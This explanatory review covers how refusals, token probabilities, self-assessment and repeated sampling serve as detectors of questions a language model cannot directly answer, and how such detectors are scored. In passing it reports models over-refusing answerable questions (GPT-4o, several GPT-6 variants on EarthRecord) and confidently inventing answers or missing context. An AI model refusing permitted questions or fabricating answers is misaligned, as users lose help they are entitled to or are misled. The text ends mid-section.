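# Refusal and internal signals as detectors of questions a language model should not answer

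## What is being detected, and how is a detector scored?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots built on such models respond to almost any question, including questions that have no correct direct answer. Researchers call these questions unanswerable and call any response that withholds a direct answer an abstention. A detector separates unanswerable questions from ordinary ones. It may use one response from the model, several responses, or numbers computed inside the model before it responds.

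Two questions about the programming language Python give a simple example of the task. The call max([3,1,4]) returns 4, but max([]) produces an error (a ValueError) because an empty list has no largest item. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, built 30 such pairs about code, 50 about mathematics and 10 about facts. The questions in each pair differ in one element, which keeps topic, length and phrasing nearly constant and leaves a detector fewer surface differences to exploit.

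A model asked what max([]) returns might say that it cannot answer, which is an explicit refusal. It might say that the call raises a ValueError. It might hedge by guessing None and adding that the guess could be wrong. Or it might confidently state that the result is 0. A fluent, confident and wrong answer like the last is a confabulation. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports similar answers from real models, which gave cot(−540°) as 0, although the cotangent is undefined there, and (1).startswith("1") as True, although it raises an error in Python.

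The confabulation is plainly a failure, but sources differ on how to count the other three. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) accepts anything that refrains from a direct answer, including a caveat or a partial answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the term partial abstention for a response that disclaims an answer and then guesses one. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, requires a "diagnostic refusal", which says that the problem has no well-defined answer as written and preferably explains why. It marks a bare refusal such as "I cannot answer that" as wrong, whereas *AbstentionBench* counts it as a success.

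### Reasons not to answer

The call max([]) is a case of formal impossibility because the rules of Python define no value for it, just as the rules of arithmetic define none for division by zero. Anyone can check the label against these rules without empirical evidence.

A question can also be defective because its premise is false. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and accepts the reply that leopards have no wings. *CREPE* (2022), a dataset of real user questions, found false presuppositions in 25% of those from online forums. It also argues that these questions do have an answer, which is the correction. That is a fair point, so the definition of an unanswerable question specifies a *direct* answer.

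Other questions could be answered if they included one more fact. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. They also create such questions from school mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question. The useful response is often to ask for the missing fact or give an answer that depends on it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) therefore grades more kinds of response than refusal and compliance, using 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises.

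More detail would not help a model answer what the capital of France will be in 2050, one of Du's factual items, because nobody knows. Most of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a benchmark that many of the experiments use, are of this kind. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that SelfAware's makers collected 2,858 candidates from question-and-answer sites and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all labelled unanswerable. These include questions without scientific consensus, speculation about the future and matters of pure taste. Such labels can become wrong if somebody finds the answer.

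An out-of-scope request may have an answer that the system cannot supply. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) gives the example of a user who wants the DVD release date of the second season of *This Is Us*. The date is September 11, 2018, but no paragraph in the Wikipedia article paired with the question gives it. *LatentRefusal* (2026) studies the same problem in systems that translate questions into database queries, where the database may lack the relevant data. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) adds requests that need a kind of input or output the system does not support, such as a request for a picture from a text-only system.

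Du and Hu warn against collapsing such classes into one, since each has a different test for truth. Judging formal impossibility requires a set of rules, judging a false premise requires knowledge of the world, and judging scope requires knowing which document or database the system has. A detector that works on one class may not work on another. The line between answerable and unanswerable questions is also unclear within datasets. Du's mathematics set labels 17 multiplied by the current number of Jupiter's moons as unanswerable, although astronomers publish a count and the product can be calculated for any given date. It also includes 0⁰, which some mathematicians leave undefined and which Python evaluates to 1. Doubtful labels like these limit the score that even an excellent detector could get.

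### Wrong answers and harmful requests

A model that multiplies 17 by 19 and writes 313 instead of 323 has failed on an answerable question. Wen and colleagues separate this problem from answerability by distinguishing three grounds for abstention: the query itself, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on SelfAware, and they answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Flagging an answerable question that the model would get wrong helps the user, but it counts as a false alarm for a detector of unanswerable questions. Wagner's experiments and the scoring below treat the two kinds of failure separately.

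Refusal of harmful requests falls under human values, but it matters here because it can have the same wording as a refusal due to missing knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts written on shared templates, such as a request for somebody's phone number. A fictional person has no number, while a real, private person may have one that the model should withhold. A detector based only on refusal wording would flag both cases.

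### Three sources of evidence

A detector can use the text of a response, a measure of the model's uncertainty, or the model's hidden states, which are its internal numerical representation of the text. The text of a response is the easiest to get, but it exists only after the model has written it. Researchers measure uncertainty either by how much repeated responses disagree or by the model's confidence in a single response. Measuring disagreement requires several responses per question. Du draws five, and *LatentRefusal* draws ten for one of its comparison methods. Confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and Wagner uses two versions of it. The average log-probability of the words in the answer requires the answer, while the spread of probabilities over the first word is available, like the hidden states, once the model has processed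 the question. Providers of commercial models often expose only the text, so Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) designed the evaluation in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* to work with text alone.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the list computed there. Before the model writes anything, it uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for each possible next token.

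*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Counting the initial list that enters the first layer, the study stores 29 lists for the last token of each question, or 59,392 numbers. The last token is a natural choice because its hidden state can draw on the whole question. Du instead averages over all the question's tokens.

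The numbers in a model's hidden state come without labels, so researchers often use a small classifier, called a probe, to find out what information they contain. When Du and Hu write that a model "knows" a question is impossible, they mean that a linear probe can detect this from the hidden state before the model writes its first word. They do not claim that the model uses this information in its output.

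### A worked example

Suppose, using invented counts, that a test set contains 50 unanswerable and 50 answerable questions, and that the model would get 40 of the answerable ones right if it answered every question. The detector is the refusal baseline, which flags a question exactly when a rule classifies the response as a refusal.

| Questions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
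| Unanswerable | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Answerable, model would be right | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Answerable, model would be wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| All | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The next table applies the usual measures to these counts, and then to a useless detector that flags every question.

| Measure | Definition | Refusal baseline | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of unanswerable questions flagged | 20/50 = 0.40 | 1.00 |
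| False-alarm rate | Share of answerable questions flagged | 5/50 = 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Precision | Share of flagged questions that are unanswerable | 20/25 = 0.80 | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| AUROC | Chance of scoring a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, ties counting half | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Coverage | Share of questions the model could answer correctly that it may still answer | 38/40 = 0.95 | 0.00 |

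Coverage, as Wagner defines it, is higher here than one minus the false-alarm rate because three of the five false alarms were on questions the model would have answered incorrectly, so the user lost no correct answers to those three.

Precision depends on the mix of questions as well as on the detector. If a quarter of the questions were unanswerable, as in the forum data of *CREPE*, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 0.57 instead of 0.80. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) therefore trims its test sets until the two classes are equal in size. Real traffic is rarely balanced, so precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to precision in use.

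Papers don't always define these measures the same way, so a reader comparing them has to check each formula. Wen and colleagues define coverage as the share of *all* questions that receive an answer, which is 0.75 in the example. Their formula for recall also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions, which lowers recall from 0.40 to 0.35. Madhusudhan and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive outcome, so their precision is the share of attempted answers that are right. That is 38 of 75, or 0.51, compared with 0.80 in the table.

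### AUROC for a yes/no detector

AUROC suits detectors that give a graded score, such as a probability or a distance. Lowering the threshold on such a score catches more unanswerable questions but also causes more false alarms, and AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank answerable questions above unanswerable ones.

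Refusal gives only yes or no, and its AUROC then reduces to simple arithmetic. Write r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, and draw one unanswerable and one answerable question at random. The detector ranks them correctly when it flags the unanswerable question and leaves the other alone, which has probability r(1 − f). They tie when it flags both or neither, with probability rf + (1 − r)(1 − f). Counting each tie as half gives

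AUROC = r(1 − f) + ½[rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)] = (1 + r − f)/2.

In the example, the detector ranks 36% of the pairs correctly and 58% tie, so AUROC is 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) proves the same result and notes that one command in the statistics package Stata counts ties as zero, which would lower the AUROC here from 0.65 to 0.36.

Muschelli's larger complaint is that the number can make a yes/no detector look adjustable. Such a detector has only one operating point, so a user cannot lower a threshold to raise its recall. A refusal baseline and a graded score that both reach 0.65 are therefore not interchangeable. A more informative comparison sets the graded score's threshold first and then compares recall and false alarms. Low recall also weighs heavily in the formula, since even a refusal baseline with no false alarms must catch more than half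 of the unanswerable questions to exceed 0.75.

### Why an F1 of 0.667 can mean nothing

F1 can be computed directly from counts as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. On the invented data this is 40/(40 + 5 + 30) = 0.533. The formula does not include answerable questions that the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

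A detector that flags every question benefits from that omission. Its recall is 1 and its precision is b, the share of unanswerable questions in the set, so F1 = 2b/(1 + b). This gives an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced set and 0.40 when a quarter of the questions are unanswerable. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything. The refusal baseline in the example scores lower than this detector, even though refusal does carry information.

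An F1 of 0.667 on a balanced set is ambiguous without a second measure. On such a set, F1 equals 2r/(1 + r + f), where r is the fraction of unanswerable questions flagged and f is the fraction of answerable questions flagged. For a yes-or-no detector such as refusal, F1 and AUROC together determine both r and f. On Du's ten factual pairs, the refusal baseline for Qwen 2.5-7B has an F1 of 0.667 and an AUROC of 0.75, so it must have flagged five of the ten unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. Flagging all twenty questions would have given the same F1 but an AUROC of 0.5.

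## How does refusal serve as a detector?

The refusal baseline needs a rule that sorts responses into refusals and answers. Two rules can classify the same response differently, so the rule is part of the detector and its mistakes count against the detector's score. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot-testing guide from Singapore's government technology agency, describes three options for free text: a keyword list, a trained classifier and a language-model judge. Developers can also tell the model to write a fixed label when it declines, or measure the probability that its response will begin with a refusal.

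### Sorting free text

Keyword matching is the option that needs the least computation. A program searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry" and labels it a refusal if it finds one. The result depends heavily on which phrases are chosen, as the table shows. The first two responses come from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), and the third is invented.

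| Question and response | "I cannot", "I am sorry" | Also "I can't" | Also "not capable of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill bed bugs: "I can't give you specific pest control advice as I'm an AI", then some general help | Answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| Why black olives are weaker than men: "Food items are not capable of having strength or weakness" | Answer | Answer | Refusal |
| Whether penguins can fly: "No, penguins are not capable of flight" | Answer | Answer | Refusal |

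Whether the bed-bug response is flagged depends on a contraction. The olive response is an abstention because it corrects a false premise, but only the longest phrase list flags it. The phrase that flags it also flags the penguin response, which correctly answers an ordinary question. Adding phrases raises both recall and false alarms because abstentions and answers share a lot of wording.

A refusal classifier is a small language model trained on responses labelled as refusals or answers. One example is a version of DistilRoBERTa from the security company ProtectAI. Such a classifier doesn't depend on exact phrases, but its training data are generic. Goh and colleagues warn that it may not recognise how a particular application words its refusals, so developers may need to train their own.

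A language-model judge is a general model instructed to classify responses. Kirichenko and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. It receives the question and the response, and must output "yes" for an abstention or "no" for anything else. The question gives the judge the information it needs to treat the olive and penguin responses differently. Judges cost more to run than a keyword search. In a pilot with two government chatbots that declined in noticeably different ways, Goh and colleagues found that judges were the most effective method and that a single judge could serve both chatbots. They recommend checking any classifier against human labels before relying on its scores.

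### How accurate are these classifiers?

Joad and colleagues compared phrase matching and WildGuard, a model built to recognise harmful requests and refusals, with human labels. They collected responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a dataset that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, and three of them independently labelled each response as a refusal or not. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, phrase matching matched the human label 90.0% of the time and WildGuard 96.3%. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of all the responses, so WildGuard looks about as reliable as a person.

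But that comparison leaves out the difficult responses. On the full set, with the majority vote as the correct label, WildGuard's agreement falls to 89.5%. The two percentages imply that it matched the majority on only about a third of the 49 disputed responses. Joad and colleagues' examples of these disputes include the bed-bug and olive responses, and a reply that asks for more details before recommending a restaurant. WildGuard labeled all of them refusals. Premise corrections and clarifying questions count as abstentions, so the 96.3% figure excludes some of the responses that matter most here.

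XSTest is also about safety. In most of its refusals, the model declines to help with something, while a good response to max([]) explains that the call raises an error. A classifier that recognises XSTest's refusals may not recognise such an explanation. The judge of Kirichenko and colleagues is more relevant because they designed it for their broad definition of abstention. It was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Joad and colleagues used a different sample and definition, so the lower figure doesn't show that the judge is worse than WildGuard.

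A judge with a 12% error rate can distort a comparison between detectors. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, and the judge labels 88% of abstentions and 88% of answers correctly. The measured recall would be 0.88 × 0.40 + 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.42, and the measured false-alarm rate would be 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.20. The judge's errors alone would lower the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.61. In general, if the judge correctly labels a share s of abstentions and a share c of answers, the gap between recall and false-alarm rate is multiplied by s + c − 1, which is 0.76 here.

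### A fixed label

Developers can avoid this problem by training the model to output a set phrase when it declines. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to put "I don't know" in a marked box, so that a program can find abstentions by exact match. The evaluation used 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. Each prompt states how much reward an abstention earns, and the researchers tried four values. The user can adjust this reward, whereas an ordinary refusal has no such setting. The original judge was still needed to classify the untrained comparison model's responses, so part of any difference between the two models could come from the change of classifier.

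Labels can also record the reason for a refusal. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had models either answer from supplied documents or return one of six codes, including one for missing information and one for a false premise. An application could use the code to decide whether to search for another document or ask the user to rephrase.

A label shows clearly whether the model abstained, but no rule for reading the text can flag a response that contains no sign of abstention, such as a confident claim that max([]) is 0. The instruction to use a label may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because it reminds the model that it can decline.

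### A graded score from the first word

A model that writes "0" may still have given some probability to a refusal. Suppose that, before its first word, it assigns 0.60 to "0", 0.15 to "Sorry" and 0.10 to "Unfortunately". The two refusal words add up to 0.25, so a detector with a threshold of 0.20 would flag the question, even though the most likely response is a confabulation.

*Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) describes two earlier ways to detect refusal from token probabilities. Arditi and colleagues added up the probabilities of a hand-picked set of refusal openings. Jain and colleagues trained models to write a special refusal token before each refusal and used that token's probability as the score. Developers can then try many thresholds without generating full responses. The first method works with an existing model but has the same weakness as keyword lists, while the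 second requires training.

Kainan and Zychlinski record the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens instead of using the hand-picked list. They then classify a new conversation by its three nearest neighbours among labelled examples. On about 3,000 conversations, this method separated refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary chat with 99.4% to 99.7% accuracy for three small models. Accuracy was still 97.4% for GPT-4o and 97.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose providers reveal only the 20 most likely tokens.

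These figures are weaker evidence here than they look, because the prompts labelled as refusals were harmful requests, which are easy to tell from ordinary chat, and the labels describe the type of prompt rather than what the model wrote. More relevant are the requests that had accidentally lost their context, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. Many of these were close to the refusals, although they were labelled as ordinary chat. The first token therefore carries some information about missing context, but Kainan and Zychlinski noticed this by inspecting examples and didn't measure recall or false alarms for it.

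The method is harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, because their first token belongs to the reasoning. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty reasoning phase and read the next token. The score therefore measures how the model would begin its answer if it skipped its reasoning, which may differ from how it responds in normal use.

### How often did models abstain in 2025?

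Accurate classification is only useful if models abstain. To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 candidate datasets and chose 20, which together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. They grouped the reasons to abstain into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, information that may be out of date, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

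Precision was generally high, so models were usually right when they abstained. Recall was very uneven, ranging from nearly perfect on a small set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Bigger models were not reliably better, and Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. A refusal is therefore a credible warning, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model should answer the question.

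Training models to reason lowered recall by an average of 24% across two pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. The reasoning models often made up the missing context. A larger reasoning budget made one of them, s1.1, more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. When the judge read these too, it found more abstentions but precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

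Two pairs are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from six families on two benchmarks. It also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and that this gap was larger than in the ordinary versions of the same models.

Muhamed and colleagues studied models that answer from documents. They began with 100 questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly, then used language models to introduce defects such as contradictions, ambiguity and missing facts. Some defects were mild enough that the model should still answer. On the resulting 1,600 items, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, chose the right refusal code for 73.0% of the items that called for one. On a harder set with several documents per question, Claude 4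 Sonnet scored 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. These scores understate detection because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure.

GPT-4o had high recall, missing only 4.3% of the cases where it should have refused in the single-document set. But it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, so its AUROC as a yes/no detector is below 0.68. Muhamed and colleagues report a high F1 for it and attribute this to extreme caution. About two-thirds of the items call for refusal, so a detector that flagged everything would already have an F1 of about 0.80.

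### Caution and judgement

A developer can make a model refuse more often just by telling it to be careful. In the earlier worked example, the model refused 20 of 50 unanswerable questions and 5 of 50 answerable ones. Suppose a cautious prompt raises these counts to 30 and 15. The refusal rate rises from 25% to 45% and recall from 0.40 to 0.60, but the false alarm rate also rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The AUROC stays at 0.65, so the model is no better at telling the two classes apart.

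Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with no significant loss of precision. But even if precision stays constant, mistaken refusals increase along with correct ones. At a precision of 0.80, every four extra correct refusals come with one extra mistaken refusal.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Refusal Index, a measure meant to be unaffected by how cautious a model is overall. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and about 0 if its refusals are unrelated to what it knows.

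The method runs the model twice, because a single run doesn't show whether the model would have answered a refused question correctly. In the first run, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, a new prompt removes the option to refuse, and the model has to answer the questions it refused before. Each question has two yes/no results: whether the model refused it and whether its answer was wrong. Pan and colleagues treat each result as depending on whether a hidden score crosses a threshold. They assume that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, find the correlation ρ that best fits the counts, and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

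In an invented example, a model refuses 60 of 120 questions and would get 60 wrong if forced to answer them all. If it refused at random, it would get about 30 of the refused questions wrong, but in this example it would get 40 wrong. When the refusal and error rates are both one half, the share of questions that are both refused and wrong equals 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Setting this to 40/120 gives ρ = 0.5 and a Refusal Index of 0.48.

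Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. To test the Refusal Index's stability, they gave five of the models prompts that encouraged more or less refusal. Between the least and the most cautious prompt, a commonly used F-score fell by an average of 0.54 on a normalised scale, while the Refusal Index rose by 0.07. That 0.07 understates how much the index changed, because rises in some models cancel falls in others. The mean absolute change was 0.18, and for Gemma-3-12B it was 0.42, so the index is much steadier than the F-score but not constant. It is also more informative about ignorance than about unanswerable questions, because the second run needs a correct answer to compare with. Pan and colleagues had to add ordinary factual questions to two datasets that lacked correct answers.

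UnknownBench tests models on unanswerable questions. Its three parts use false premises (FalseQA), invented concepts (NEC) and real questions in which a made-up concept replaces a noun (RefuNQ). In August 2026, *Stick to What You Know* reported results for versions of Qwen 3 4B trained on different data. The standard version was trained on ordinary example answers. For the Recall Rewrite version, the researchers first removed claims that the base model could not recall consistently, and sometimes replaced the whole answer with a refusal. The false-alarm rates below follow from the reported precision and recall, and AUROC equals the reported accuracy because the two classes are the same size.

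| Test and training | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA, standard | 0.566 | 0.115 | 0.831 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| FalseQA, Recall Rewrite | 0.641 | 0.225 | 0.740 | 0.687 | 0.708 |
| NEC, standard | 0.439 | 0.117 | 0.790 | 0.564 | 0.661 |
| NEC, Recall Rewrite | 0.663 | 0.266 | 0.714 | 0.688 | 0.699 |
| RefuNQ, standard | 0.507 | 0.242 | 0.677 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
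| RefuNQ, Recall Rewrite | 0.791 | 0.473 | 0.626 | 0.699 | 0.659 |

Recall Rewrite increased recall on all three parts and about doubled the false-alarm rate. On NEC and RefuNQ, recall rose more than false alarms, so the model got slightly better at separating the classes. On FalseQA it got slightly worse, even though its F1 went up. Recall Rewrite's F1 scores are all within 0.04 of 0.667, the score a detector would get by flagging every question.

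### Models of late 2026

Developers have since replaced the models behind the 2025 results. A more current source is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. When the benchmark was introduced, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had a net score of 67 on a scale where 0 means equal numbers of each, although the newer version of the benchmark had dropped questions that had become too easy.

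A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgement. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is over half of those it did not get right. The most knowledgeable model therefore still often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The benchmark's questions all have answers, so it can't show how the models treat questions that have none.

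In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had a version with the correct answer among the options and a version with another wrong answer in its place. Both versions let the model abstain. With the correct answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average.

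Astra's abstention rate increased the most when no correct option was available, but the increase was 11.1 points, equivalent to an AUROC of just 0.56. Astra also had the best F1 for abstention, 0.618, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0.667. Some of the abstentions with the correct answer present were probably sensible, because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding has reason to decline. Even so, abstention gave little indication of whether a correct option was available.

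Recall was much higher in *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models that use tools to answer questions about satellite images. Twelve of its questions lack the evidence for an answer, and each model tried them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. But some of the newest models also abstained on many answerable questions. On answerable recognition questions, GPT-6.1 Sol abstained in 29.7% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 38.8% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9%, usually after two or three tool calls and mostly without viewing an image. Terra declined 28 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of the 28 correctly every time.

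## Can the model's confidence or repeated answers do better?

A refusal baseline misses a confidently worded claim that max([]) is 0, but the model may be less certain of that claim than of a correct answer. If so, a measure of uncertainty could separate the two.

Most studies of these measures use answerable questions and check whether a score separates the model's wrong answers from its right ones. A direct answer to an unanswerable question is always wrong, so the same score might flag it too. That works only if the model is uncertain about such answers. Later sections examine whether it is, using matched pairs, database requests and false premises.

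### Confidence in one answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore use the mean token log-probability,

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N,

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability of the first one. A mean near zero indicates confidence. They say that this averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

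Averaging over an answer's tokens can hide an uncertain word among predictable ones. Suppose a model gives "0" a probability of 0.40. If it writes only "0", the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.40. If it writes "The result is 0" and gives each of the first three words 0.99, the mean rises to 0.79, although the probability of "0" is still 0.40. Some detectors instead use the lowest token probability in the answer, which is 0.40 in both cases.

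Next-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all next tokens. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which gives 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. Unlike the probability of the chosen token, entropy also depends on how the other tokens share the remaining probability. If the top token has 0.95 and one other token has the remaining 0.05, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If 50 other tokens share the 0.05 equally, it is 0.57 bits. A detector can use the entropy at the first token or average it over the whole answer.

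### Asking the model to assess itself

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is true. After the model answers, a second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)".

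With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%. Adding 20 solved examples made it better calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. In one example, the question is who was the third US president, and the samples are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. The prompt then contains direct evidence that the model's answers vary, so this version of P(True) is partly a sampling method and needs as much compute as one.

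P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict the share that were correct. This form of P(IK) needs training, unlike the other signals here. When a 52-billion-parameter model was trained this way only on trivia, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on maths word problems and 0.606 on story completion. An unanswerable question has no correct answers to sample, so its ideal P(IK) is 0. However, the training questions all had answers, so P(IK) may not fall to 0 on unanswerable questions.

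Signals that need neither training nor an answer have done worse. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested how well several of these signals predicted whether Qwen3-4B could solve a maths problem. The best had a macro F1 of 0.57. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so a detector that flags everything can't get a high score on a balanced set.

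The simplest option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works through any text interface, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systematic overconfidence as a common limitation. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47 for separating right from wrong answers. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for four small open models, which were most confident when they made things up. Treating high confidence as a sign of error would raise those AUROCs to 0.64 to 0.72, but it would give only 0.53 for Apple's model, which suggests that the reversal isn't dependable.

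### How repeated answers become a score

A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same answer.

To compute a self-consistency score, a program asks the same question several times and reduces each response to its final answer. It then counts how often the most common answer appears:

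score = 1 − (majority count / number of samples).

This is harder for free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, in which a program samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups instead of over tokens. To group the answers, a second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question. The original method weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that uses each group's share of the samples, so it works with text alone, and found that it performed about as well.

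The table applies the self-consistency score and discrete semantic entropy to three invented sets of responses to max([]).

| Five responses | Self-consistency score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, None, 0, −1, [] | 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 | 1.92 bits |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 − 5/5 = 0 | 0 bits |
| Five refusals with the same meaning | 1 − 5/5 = 0 | 0 bits |

In the first row, one group has a share of 0.4 and three have 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.92. The other two rows score zero, and so would five correct answers to max([3,1,4]). Both scores depend only on how the responses divide into groups, so they can't distinguish a repeated error from a repeated refusal or a repeated correct answer.

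Semantic entropy makes slightly finer distinctions than self-consistency. If three of five answers agree, the self-consistency score is 0.4 whether or not the other two agree with each other. Semantic entropy is 0.97 bits if they do and 1.37 bits if they don't.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a real case with the same pattern as the first row. Qwen 0.5B answered a multiple-choice question with "D", which was wrong, at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. The two signals disagree, but a model that gives "D" nearly all the probability should almost never produce three other letters in five draws, so the two measurements probably used different settings.

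Semantic entropy also depends on how answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when BSkyB's digital service launched, where some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Their method put these in separate groups and so treated a correct answer as doubtful. Refusals can be split in the same way. "I don't know" doesn't imply "an empty list has no maximum", so a model that abstained five times could get a high entropy score. Sometimes two different answers are both defensible. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, point out that the Philadelphia Eagles' Super Bowl win could be dated to 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

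### When sampling works

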